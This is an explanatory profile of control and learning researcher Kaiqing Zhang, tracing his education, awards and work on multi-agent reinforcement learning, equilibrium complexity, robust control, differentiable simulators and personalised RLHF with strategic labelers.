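# Kaiqing Zhang: career and research, from multi-agent reinforcement learning to language models

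## Education, appointments and honours

Kaiqing Zhang is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland, College Park. His research combines reinforcement learning, control theory and game theory. He mostly studies the mathematics of several learners that share one environment, and in some recent papers he asks the same questions about large language models.

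Reinforcement learning is learning what to do by trial, from rewards received over time. The learner ends up with a policy, a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Control theory is the older engineering discipline of steering a system that changes over time, such as an aircraft or a boiler, so that it stays stable even when the measurements are noisy and the engineer's model is slightly wrong. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

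In *Reinforcement Learning Is All a Game for Kaiqing Zhang* (2023), a profile by UMIACS, one of Maryland's computing institutes, Zhang uses self-driving cars as an example. Each car's goals are to arrive soon, avoid congestion and hit nothing. Holding the lane on a wet road is a control problem. Learning from experience when to change lanes is reinforcement learning, and the resulting rule is the car's policy. But whether a lane change helps depends on what the car behind does, and if that car is learning too, a policy that worked last month may no longer work. Most of Zhang's research is about how to learn when others are also learning.

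### From Tsinghua to Maryland

Zhang entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011, having been pre-admitted for winning a first prize in the National Physics Olympiad, and graduated in 2015 with a degree in automation and a second degree in economics. In 2017, Zhang received two master's degrees from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, one in electrical and computer engineering and one in applied mathematics.

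Zhang's early Illinois papers are largely about electricity. According to his CV, he was an intern at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado in the summer of 2016, and between 2016 and 2018 he published on modelling the loads on a grid, on how an electricity retailer should bid and set prices, and on running electric drones together with the power network that supplies them. One 2018 paper deals with managing a local grid through a communication network with only local links. This is similar to the learning problem he took up the same year, in which each learner can communicate only with its neighbours.

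Zhang had played Go as a child, and according to UMIACS, the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo led him to turn to machine learning and write a dissertation on reinforcement learning with several agents. He worked on the doctorate from August 2017 to May 2021 under Tamer Başar, a control and game theorist, and spent time at the Army Research Laboratory in 2018 and at Amazon's AI labs in 2019. His thesis is titled *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent and Robust Control Systems*.

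Zhang began a postdoc at MIT in May 2021, split between the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His hosts were Asuman Ozdaglar, Russ Tedrake and Constantinos Daskalakis. From January to May 2022 he was a research fellow in a programme on learning and games at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, where the statistician Michael I. Jordan mentored him.

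Sources differ on when Zhang started at the University of Maryland. His CV dates his assistant professorship there from October 2021, but also lists his MIT postdoc as running until October 2022. The university's notice of 10 October 2022, *Kaiqing Zhang joins ECE and ISR as a joint appointment faculty member*, says he arrived "this fall", and its *Staff Directory* dates the start of his teaching to January 2023. The directory entry also mentions a deferral, which probably explains the gap. If so, the appointment formally began in 2021, Zhang moved in autumn 2022, and he taught his first course, on decision making under uncertainty, in spring 2023.

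The University of Maryland's *Faculty Directory*, in a version that includes an award from 2026, still lists Zhang as an assistant professor. It places him in electrical and computer engineering, the Institute for Systems Research and the Maryland Robotics Center. His own web page adds the computer science department, the Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), the Center for Machine Learning and the university's interdisciplinary AI institute.

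### Collaborators

Başar co-authored most of the papers from Zhang's doctoral years. Zhuoran Yang worked with them on learners connected by a network with no central coordinator. In their 2019 survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the three observed that the field had impressive applications, including Go and poker, but rather little theory to explain them. Zhang worked with Bin Hu on robust control, the design of controllers that keep working when the model of the system is inaccurate. Hu, Zhang and Başar also studied a version of reinforcement learning in which the learner prepares for bad conditions by facing an imagined opponent that tries to disrupt it.

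Zhang worked on a different subject with each of the MIT hosts, and a two-page research summary, *Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, 2025), helps to distinguish them. Zhang, Ozdaglar and Muhammed Sayin studied what happens in the long run when players learn on their own, without anyone computing an equilibrium for them, and wrote an invited chapter on the question for the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians. Chanwoo Park joined Zhang and Ozdaglar for a 2023 paper on games among many players who interact across a network. The work with Daskalakis and Noah Golowich is about how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium. The work with Tedrake is on robotics. Besides the paper on simulators described below, Zhang and Tedrake worked with others on a way to merge the policies of a fleet of robots, and applied it to data from Amazon warehouses.

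Zhang's doctoral student at Maryland, Xiangyu Liu, has worked with him on agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. According to Zhang, their 2023 conference paper on this was the first he submitted with a student of his own.

### Two prizes in 2022

The Coordinated Science Laboratory at Illinois gave Zhang its PhD thesis award in October 2022. The University of Maryland's *New ECE/ISR assistant professor wins award for dissertation* describes the thesis as work on reinforcement learning with provable guarantees, for systems with uncertain models and several decision-makers. (A later university notice dates the award to 2021, which is the year of the thesis itself.)

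A few months earlier, Zhang had shared a bigger prize, a 2022 Outstanding Paper Award from the International Conference on Machine Learning. The winning paper, by H.J. Terry Suh, Max Simchowitz, Zhang and Tedrake, is one Zhang regards as his first attempt at robotics research.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) examines physics programs that compute both the outcome of a simulated motion and its exact gradient, which describes how the outcome would change if the robot's policy changed slightly. Roboticists hoped these gradients would speed up learning compared with the usual method, which adds random noise to the robot's actions and checks which noise helped. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues found that they do on smooth problems, but that where bodies collide, stick or slip, the exact gradients can mislead the learner and the cruder method can work better.

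A step function shows why. Let the cost *f* be 1 when θ + *w* ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where θ is the number to tune and *w* is random noise. The learner wants to lower the average cost *F*(θ), which is the probability that *w* ≥ −θ. *F* rises smoothly with θ, so the learner should lower θ. But the step is flat on both sides of the jump, so the gradient is zero in every run, and so is the average over any number of runs. Because every run gives the same gradient, the estimate also looks perfectly reliable. The noise method uses only the costs, and its estimate is right on average.

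Replacing the step with a steep ramp, as many simulators do for friction, removes the bias in theory, but most of it remains in practice because nearly every run still lands on a flat part. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". They illustrate it with a quantity that equals 1/β with small probability β and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 1. If β is one in a thousand, a batch of 100 runs will be all zeros about nine times in ten, with an average of 0 and no variance. This is a problem for earlier schemes that mixed the two kinds of estimate, because they gave more weight to whichever estimate varied less.

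Stiff and chaotic systems cause a different problem, because their exact gradients are right on average but extremely noisy. In a simulated task where one block pushes another, exact gradients worked better than the cruder method when the contact behaved like a soft spring (stiffness 10) and worse when it behaved like a hard one (stiffness 1000). With a double pendulum, exact gradients became noisier than the cruder method's estimates as the simulated time grew longer.

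The proposed remedy is a weighted mixture,

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,$$

where $\hat g_1$ averages the exact gradients and $\hat g_0$ comes from the noise method. The weight α minimises the observed variance, subject to the condition

$$\varepsilon + \alpha\,\lVert \hat g_1 - \hat g_0\rVert \le \gamma.$$

Here ε is a margin of error for $\hat g_0$, and γ is the error the user will accept. If the two estimates differ a lot, the condition requires a smaller α and the learner relies more on the noise method. The team tested this on a simulated tennis task in which a paddle must bounce balls to a target. With exact gradients alone, the paddle missed many of the balls. The noise method and the mixture both found a good policy, the mixture slightly faster.

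In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues at the University of Tokyo reran the 2022 experiments by Suh and colleagues and confirmed that empirical bias makes variance-based mixing fail near collisions. But they had to tune the 2022 method's γ by hand for each task, over a range from 0.005 to 100 million. They also tried three standard benchmarks, which involved a balancing pole, a hopping robot and a four-legged robot. Bias did not become the main obstacle for the two walking robots, even when they made the contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer. The 2022 method did no better than plain weighting by variance, and on both walking robots a version that sets the weights separately at each time step, with no check for discontinuities, did better still. So the failure that Suh and colleagues described is real,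 but it seems to matter less than noise on these common benchmarks.

### Grants and awards at Maryland

In December 2024, Zhang received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, one of its most prestigious grants for early-career faculty. The award is worth $538,000 over five years, according to the University of Maryland's *Zhang Receives NSF CAREER Award*. The project concerns agents with what control theorists call information constraints. Each agent sees only part of the situation, perhaps late or through noisy sensors, and different agents see different parts. Zhang compares them to the blind men in the fable who each feel one piece of an elephant.

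Control theorists have long known that such constraints can make joint decisions very hard, but they mostly assumed that the agents have a full model of their world. Zhang wants to know how much data and computation the agents need when they must also learn the model. He and his students had already shown that some patterns of information-sharing between agents make learning efficient, and had proved that giving learners extra information in training helps, even though they will lack it later. The proposal also covers the collective behaviour that emerges when agents under these constraints each learn independently.

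In February 2025 Zhang received a Young Investigator award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). The programme funds basic research by people a few years past the doctorate who show "exceptional ability and promise" (AFOSR's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* for the following round, 2025).

Zhang received the George Corcoran Memorial Award on 9 September 2025, according to the University of Maryland's *ECE Announces 2025 Annual Awards with Ceremony and Reception* (2025). The university's electrical and computer engineering department presents the award each year to a young faculty member for contributions to teaching and educational leadership. Before receiving it, Zhang had taught the department's control systems course several times, as well as a course on optimal control.

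The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence selected Zhang for its New Faculty Highlights programme, and ICML named him an outstanding meta-reviewer in 2025. The University of Maryland also lists faculty awards from Cisco and JP Morgan, and one from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research.

Zhang's most recent major honour is the 2026 Donald P. Eckman Award of the American Automatic Control Council. The council has given the award to researchers under 35 since 1964, and it is among the most prestigious in control theory, according to the University of Maryland's *ECE Professor Kaiqing Zhang Receives Donald P. Eckman Award*. The council cited Zhang mainly for work on learning in control and decision-making, especially in dynamic games, multi-agent systems and robust control, "with applications to robotics and generative-AI agent systems". None of the council's published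 citations for earlier winners, which go back to 2002, mentions generative AI.

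## Learning when several agents decide at once

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show a coin. Ann wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Ann if they differ. Suppose Ben shows heads 60% of the time. Ann then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round by always showing heads, and any decent learning rule will lead her to do so. But Ben is learning too, and as Ann shows more heads, he learns to show more tails. Once he shows tails 60% of the time, Ann loses an average of 0.2 a round by showing heads. She switches to tails, he switches back to heads, and the cycle can repeat forever.

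The usual guarantees for a single learner don't apply here, because they assume that the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same distribution of results. When Ann and Ben are both learning, each one's changing behavior makes the other's old data less reliable. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, and it can keep independent learners from converging even when they share a goal.

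### Games and equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If Ben does so, Ann earns 0 on average whatever she does, so she has no reason to change, and the same is true for Ben. If Ben instead shows heads 60% of the time, Ann does best by always showing heads, and then Ben does best by always showing tails.

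Most of Zhang's theory concerns Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step of a Markov game, the players choose actions, which together with the current state determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

Matching pennies with a second round is a small example. If both players show heads, Ben must pay Ann another 2 in the next round. Otherwise the game ends. With γ = 1/2, the later payment is worth 1 at the start, so two heads are now worth 2 to Ann. Playing half and half is no longer an equilibrium, because if Ben does so, Ann earns an average of 0.5 from heads and 0 from tails. In the new equilibrium, both players show heads 40% of the time. Ann then earns 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 from heads and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from tails, and Ben loses 0.2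 whichever he shows. The right choice in one round therefore depends on the value of the next, and in bigger games that value depends on policies the players are still revising.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is looser than a Nash equilibrium because the players may link their actions through a shared signal. It is a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by switching in advance to one fixed action. For example, two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −10 each. A traffic light picks one of them at random to go, so each averages 0.5 by obeying it. A driver who ignored the light and always went would average (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, and one who always waited would get 0, so neither gains by switching. Obeying the light isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise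 independently. If each driver independently went half the time, they would crash in a quarter of cases.

One condition covers both notions. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for player *i*'s expected discounted reward under joint policy π. Then π is a coarse correlated equilibrium, up to an error ε, if

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) \le V_i(\pi) + \varepsilon$$

for every player *i* and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$, while the others keep to their part of π. If the players also randomise independently, π is a Nash equilibrium up to the same error.

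### Agents with a common goal

Learning can also be difficult when agents share a goal. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that try to maximise the average of everyone's rewards. Each agent sees the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. A central controller that collected the rewards would turn this into ordinary reinforcement learning, but many sensor networks and traffic systems have no such controller, and where one exists it can become a bottleneck or a target for attack. The agents therefore communicate only with their neighbours on a network whose links may change over time.

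Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates how good a joint action is for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log \pi^i(s,a^i)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

where *J* is the long-run average reward across the network, $\theta^i$ holds the adjustable numbers in agent *i*'s policy, and *Q* is the true value of joint action *a* in state *s*. This means that an agent can work out its own share of the improvement without knowing anyone else's policy, provided it has a good estimate of *Q*. But *Q* depends on rewards it can't see.

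To get around this, each agent updates its critic with its own reward, sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours, and takes a weighted average of its own parameters and those it receives. Suppose three agents stand in a row with estimates of 0, 3 and 9. Under one standard choice of weights, one round of averaging gives 1, 4 and 7, and a second gives 2, 4 and 6. With more rounds, all three estimates approach 4, the average of the original values, even though the agents at the two ends never communicate directly. No agent sends its rewards or policy, so those stay private.

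The convergence proof covers critics that are weighted sums of fixed features. With probability 1, all the critics reach the same estimate that a learner with access to every reward would reach. The actors learn more slowly, so that the critics' estimates stay current, and settle near a local optimum if the features describe the game well. The proof also assumes that the network is sufficiently connected on average, and it gives no rate of convergence. It doesn't extend to neural networks, for which this kind of value estimate can fail to converge even with a single learner. *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) nevertheless uses neural networks, and takes its model of networked agents from the 2018 paper.

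### Two opponents

Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are at the other extreme. One way to avoid non-stationarity in these games is to learn the rules of the game from data first, and only then work out how to play.

Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, asked how much data this takes. They assume a simulator that will return a random next state for any state and pair of actions. The method queries every combination equally often, records how frequently each next state comes up, and solves the estimated game as if it were the real one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

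$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of actions each player has, and ε is the error allowed. Halving the error takes four times the data. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the players look about ten times further ahead, takes a thousand times the data.

Zhang and colleagues call this "near-optimal", meaning close to the fewest samples any method would need. They proved that if the learner doesn't know the rewards while collecting data, no method can beat this formula by more than logarithmic factors, because any pair of actions might matter and the learner has to try them all. If the rewards are known from the start, the lower bound has |*A*| + |*B*| in place of |*A*||*B*|. With 100 states, 10 actions per player, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (on a scale of values from 0 to 10), the method needs about 10 million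 samples and this lower bound is about 2 million, a ratio of 5. With 100 actions per player, the ratio would be 50. The gap disappears if one player has only one action, so it reflects a real difference between learning alone and learning against an opponent.

Sampling every combination does, however, let a designer reuse the same data to try many different reward functions, with only a logarithmic increase in the number of samples. The formula holds for estimating the value of the game with any good solver, but it holds for finding the equilibrium policies only if the solver is "smooth", meaning that its policies change only a little when the estimated values do. Without a smooth solver, the proven bound has $(1-\gamma)^5$ in the denominator.

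Many players have no simulator and can't observe their opponent. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered players who see only the current state and their own rewards, remember their own actions, and need not know that an opponent exists.

Each player keeps two kinds of estimate: $\hat q(s,a)$, for what its own action *a* is worth in state *s*, and $\hat v(s)$, for what the state is worth overall. After receiving a reward *r* and moving to state *s′*, it makes the updates

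$$\hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \hat v(s') - \hat q(s,a)\,],$$

$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \beta\,\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\hat q(s,a') - \hat v(s)\Big].$$

It then plays the actions with higher $\hat q$ more often, while still trying the others. (The actual rule also updates the estimates for rarely used actions in bigger steps, so that they don't fall behind.) These formulas don't include the opponent, but its behaviour affects the rewards, so $\hat q$ indirectly reflects how the opponent plays.

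This works because the two estimates are learned at different speeds. The step β shrinks faster than α, so $\hat v$ changes more slowly than $\hat q$. Suppose Ann and Ben had to learn what the second round of the two-round pennies game was worth. If their estimates jumped about, they would be playing a different first round every time. If the estimates move slowly, the first round is nearly a fixed game for long stretches, and simple learning rules converge in fixed zero-sum games. In one of the paper's simulations, α is $c^{-0.9}$ and β is $c^{-1}$ at the *c*-th visit to a state, which is enough separation for the proof. The slow step is then half the size of the fast one at the thousandth visit and a quarter of it at the millionth.

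If both players follow these rules, their value estimates converge with probability 1 to the equilibrium values, and a weighted average of each player's policies over time converges to an equilibrium policy. If only one player follows them and the opponent settles into a fixed policy, the learner ends up with a best response. The exact result requires every state to stay reachable whatever the players do, because a game stuck in one state gives no more data about the rest. Under the weaker condition that some sequence of actions links any two states, the players get only close to equilibrium. Like the result for networked agents, this one holds in the limit, and Sayin and colleagues don't bound how long convergence takes.

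### Equilibria that are hard to find

Most real interactions mix cooperation and conflict. Outside zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute in general, even for a one-shot game, while a coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game is easy to compute. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) showed that the easy case does not carry over to Markov games, at least for stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step.

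Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, even approximately, is PPAD-hard. An efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria of one-shot games. Computer scientists therefore take PPAD-hardness as strong evidence that no efficient method exists. The result holds even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of γ = 1/2, so the difficulty doesn't depend on having many players or a long horizon.

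Correlation doesn't help when players take turns, because only one player acts in each state and there are no simultaneous actions for a shared signal to coordinate. The two kinds of equilibrium therefore coincide. The proof then builds a game that works like a circuit. In each state one player chooses 0 or 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents a number on a wire. Rewards and transitions force those numbers, at equilibrium, to satisfy gates such as "add these two" or "compare these two". Finding the equilibrium therefore gives consistent values for the whole circuit, and finding such values was already known to be PPAD-hard.

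The theorem has two versions. In the first, no player may gain much by changing strategy from any starting state, and the problem is hard even for a fixed, fairly loose accuracy. In the second, this condition has to hold only on average over starting states. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the second version is hard when the required accuracy tightens as the number of states grows. For a fixed accuracy, their result relies on "PCP for PPAD", a conjecture that was unproven when they wrote.

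A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute when policies can depend on the step number. At the last step, only immediate rewards matter, so the players face a one-shot game, whose equilibrium is easy to compute. The players' values in that equilibrium then determine the game at the step before, and so on back to the first step. This method doesn't work for stationary policies because they have no last step to start from.

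This backward calculation needs a known game. For players who must learn the game as they go, Daskalakis and colleagues designed an algorithm called SPoCMAR. It also works backwards, and at each state every player uses a no-regret rule, one that on average does about as well as the best single action in hindsight. The algorithm treats poorly explored states as if they paid the maximum reward, which gives the players a reason to visit them, and it saves the policies that reached new states so that the players can get back there. The number of plays it needs grows, up to logarithms, as

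$$\frac{H^{10}\,|S|^3 A}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where *H* is the number of steps in one play and *A* is the largest number of actions any one player has. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but *A* is still 10. Earlier methods for learning policies of this kind needed data exponential in the number of players. The power of *H* is less encouraging. Doubling the length of a play multiplies the bound by 1,024, so this is better read as a proof that efficient learning is possible than as a practical recipe. The players don't have to communicate, but they do need a common source of random numbers, both to learn and to play.

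All of this is consistent with the convergence results for teams and opponents. A zero-sum game has a single value, so Ann and Ben's separate estimates have the same target. The networked agents share an objective and look only for a local optimum of it. For self-interested players in general, the hardness theorem applies to every learning method, because any method that efficiently learned a stationary equilibrium would also efficiently compute one. An efficient method must therefore either handle a narrower class of games or drop the demand for one fixed rule.

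### Robust control

The other half of Zhang's thesis also deals with a kind of opponent, the disturbances and modelling errors that might push a system off course. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) considers a controller that must keep a cost low under random noise (the H2 part) while limiting how much the system can amplify the worst disturbance (the H∞ part). That limit guarantees stability even if the engineer's model is wrong by up to a known amount, so a learning method should respect it at every step. In a simpler classic problem, where the controller only has to keep the system stable, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of the safe region, so any method that keeps lowering the cost stays inside. With the H∞ limit, the cost can stay finite at the edge, so a step that lowers it might cross over. Zhang and his co-authors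 proved that for two of the three methods they studied, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, the direction of the steps keeps the controller inside the region without any explicit correction, which is what "implicit regularization" means here. Both methods also reach the best controller overall, although the problem has a shape in which such methods could in principle get stuck. The result applies to linear systems whose state the controller can measure.

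### Agents that see different things

In all four multi-agent results, every player sees the current state, whereas Zhang's CAREER project studies agents that are only partly informed. Control theorists use the term "information structure" for who knows what, and when. According to the University of Maryland, Zhang proposed to study further information structures from control theory, as well as new ones that have appeared in practical multi-agent learning. The project also covers agents that learn independently. Economists sometimes justify equilibrium as the long-run result of such learning, and Zhang gives the example of traffic, where drivers who each look after themselves can settle into a stable pattern. He wants to extend this idea to games that change over time and whose players see different things. The plan includes tests with partners in robotics, autonomous vehicles, logistics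 and finance.

A recent result takes up the case where agents can choose what to tell each other. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, studied a team with a shared reward. At each step the agents first decide which of their past observations and actions to share, then act. They maximise the expected total of

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(r_h-\kappa_h),$$

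where $r_h$ is the team's reward at step *h* and $\kappa_h$ is the cost of communicating. Two warehouse robots, for instance, might each see one aisle and have to decide whether a warning is worth the battery power. Some information may also reach everyone automatically, under a fixed "baseline" arrangement.

The problem is intractable in general. It becomes more manageable when the baseline is quasi-classical, which roughly means that if one agent's action affects what another sees, the second agent also knows what the first knew when it acted, and so doesn't have to guess the reasons for the action. But a message is an action that changes what others know, so communication can destroy this property. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which it survives, and show that without them the problem can become hard again. For several examples that meet the conditions, their algorithms need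 quasi-polynomial time and data, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. These guarantees are for teams, while the CAREER project also covers agents whose objectives conflict.

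## Training a model on feedback from people who disagree

In March and April 2024, Zhang released two papers on language models, both with Chanwoo Park and Asuman Ozdaglar at MIT. For the first, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, they had language models play games. The second, *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is about the people whose judgements shape how such models answer. These people want different things and may try to steer the result, so the problem has a lot in common with the games in Zhang's earlier work.

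### One reward for everyone

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeler sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In reinforcement learning terms, the question is the state, the answer is the action, and the language model is the policy.

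To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person with reward function *r* prefers answer *A* to answer *B* with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to all of someone's scores would not change their choices.

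The usual method fits one reward function to everybody's choices. Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The best single fit scores the blunt answer about 0.4 higher, as if every labeler leaned slightly towards bluntness, although each has a firm preference one way or the other. Training then pushes the model towards bluntness for all users, and Park and colleagues worry that minorities will lose out this way whenever their tastes differ from the majority's.

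### A reward for each person

A separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train it. Park and colleagues' first proposal is to share most of the learning. Person *i*'s reward for answer *x* is the inner product

$$r_i(x)=\langle \psi(x),\theta_i\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\psi_j(x)\,\theta_{ij},$$

where ψ(*x*) is a list of *k* features of the answer, the same for everyone, and $\theta_i$ is a list of the weights that person *i* puts on them. One can think of the features as accuracy, warmth and brevity, although the method learns them from data and they may not correspond to anything with a name. Everyone's comparisons help to learn ψ, and only the *k* weights have to come from the individual.

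The benefit of sharing features is easiest to see in the linear case. Suppose a language model already turns each answer into *d* = 4,096 numbers, and there are *N* = 1,000 people. Learning a separate weight for every number and every person means estimating *Nd* = 4,096,000 quantities. With *k* = 10 shared features, there are *dk* = 40,960 shared quantities and *Nk* = 10,000 personal weights, for a total of 50,960, about 80 times fewer. The number of comparisons needed grows with these counts, though it doesn't equal them. The benefit depends on having many people. With only ten, the shared method would have 41,060 quantities to estimate and the separate method 40,960.

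It also depends on the labelers being diverse. Park and colleagues assume that the labelers' weights cover all *k* directions reasonably evenly. If no labeler cared about warmth, the comparisons would contain no information about how to measure it, and the system would do badly for a later user who did care. So disagreement, which ordinary RLHF treats as noise, is useful here.

I'd-rather-not-share cases are harder: the method assumes that a single set of *k* features is enough for everyone.

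If someone cares mainly about whether an answer respects a local dialect, for example, and none of the ten features captures that, their reward function will fit poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such assumptions restrictive and drop them in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*. They combine the parameters of all the personal reward functions and learn a compact correction to the whole collection, so that people can share structure without sharing a fixed list of features. They too prove bounds on the data required.

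Park and colleagues concede that their guarantee isn't tight. It falls short of the best possible by a factor of √*k*, or about three when *k* = 10. Treating every disagreement as a difference in taste also creates a practical problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that labelers differ in expertise and attention as well as in values. A personal reward model fitted to a careless labeler will partly reproduce the carelessness.

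Their second proposal is to sort people into clusters and learn one reward model per cluster. This trades bias, the error from lumping different people together, against variance, the error from having too little data. Suppose four people's ideal answer lengths are 1, 2, 9 and 10 on some scale, and the data from any one of them gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 4. A single pooled estimate has a variance of only 1, but it centres on 5.5, which suits nobody, and its average squared error is 17.25. Four separate estimates have an average squared error of 4. Two clusters, one for the people at 1 and 2 and one for those at 9 and 10, do best, with 2.25. (This takes the right clusters as given, and finding them also needs data.)

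The evidence for these methods is mainly mathematical. Park and colleagues' experiments use Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. This is a fairly easy test, because people disagree less deeply about summaries than about politics or religion.

### One model for everyone

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning each person's preferences without merging them, because any way of merging them favours some values over others. But a developer may be unable to tell users apart, or may want everyone to get the same answer on questions of fact or safety. Park and colleagues therefore also study how to combine personal rewards into one.

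Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for merging people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One way around the theorem is to use numerical scores, which also record how much better one option is than another. Park and colleagues consider a family of rules with one adjustable number α:

$$R_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i(x)}\Big)\quad(\alpha\neq 0),$$

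with the plain average at α = 0. As α becomes more negative, the lowest scores count for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied person matters.

Suppose two people score answer *A* at 3 and 0, and both score answer *B* at 1. *A* has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. With α = −1, *A* gets about 0.64 and *B* gets 1, so *B* wins. *B* also wins if only the minimum counts. A designer who wants to protect the person who scored *A* at 0 would choose a negative α.

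Unfortunately, this choice can depend on something that comparisons don't reveal. Add 5 to both of the second person's scores. That person still prefers *B* by 1, and would make exactly the same choices as before, but two of the three rules now give a different result:

| Rule | Original scores: *A*, *B* | Shifted scores: *A*, *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 1.5, 1 → *A* | 4, 3.5 → *A* |
| α = −1 | 0.64, 1 → *B* | 3.57, 1.69 → *A* |
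| Minimum | 0, 1 → *B* | 3, 1 → *A* |

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Under mild conditions, weighted averages (plus a constant) are the only rules that rank answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Any other α requires a separate decision about where to put the zero of each person's reward scale, which no number of comparisons can determine. I think this is the most serious problem with the α family, though it is as much a problem with the data as with the rule.

 

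Two other teams were working on similar questions at the same time. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues maximised the reward of the worst-off group, which raises the same problem of where to set each reward's zero. Huiying Zhong and colleagues analysed several ways of combining rewards, mostly for linear models. Park and colleagues allow more general reward functions and, unlike either team, consider labellers who lie.

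### Labelers who exaggerate

In this part of the paper, labelers give probabilities instead of picking the better answer. A labeler might put 0.6 on answer *A* and 0.4 on answer *B*, and the system combines these reports without first estimating anyone's rewards.

Suppose the system averages the labelers' reports, and a second labeler reports 1/3 for *A* and 2/3 for *B*. If the first labeler honestly reports 0.6 for *A* and 0.4 for *B*, the average for *A* is about 0.47. But by reporting 13/15 for *A* and 2/15 for *B*, the first labeler can move the average to exactly 0.6 and 0.4. People do something similar when they give a restaurant one star to lower a rating they think is too high.

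Park and colleagues' remedy comes from auction theory. Each labeler pays a cost equal to the loss that their report imposes on the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a labeler's loss be the squared distance between the final probability of *A* and the one they wanted. Without the first labeler, the result would be 1/3 and the second labeler would lose nothing. If the result is *p*, the first labeler's loss and cost add up to

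$$(p-0.6)^2+\big(p-\tfrac13\big)^2.$$

This total is smallest when *p* is halfway between 0.6 and 1/3, which is where an honest report puts it. The first labeler's total is about 0.036 with the honest report and 0.071 with the exaggerated one. The same reasoning works whatever the second labeler reports, so nobody has to guess what the others will do. Park and colleagues prove that their mechanism makes truthful reporting the best strategy and that the resulting rule maximises a measure of the group's overall welfare.

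The proof requires labelers to care about both the final model and the charge, and to weigh them against each other as the mechanism assumes. A crowdworker paid a fixed fee per comparison may not care about the model at all. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) regard payments as often impractical and look for a method without them.

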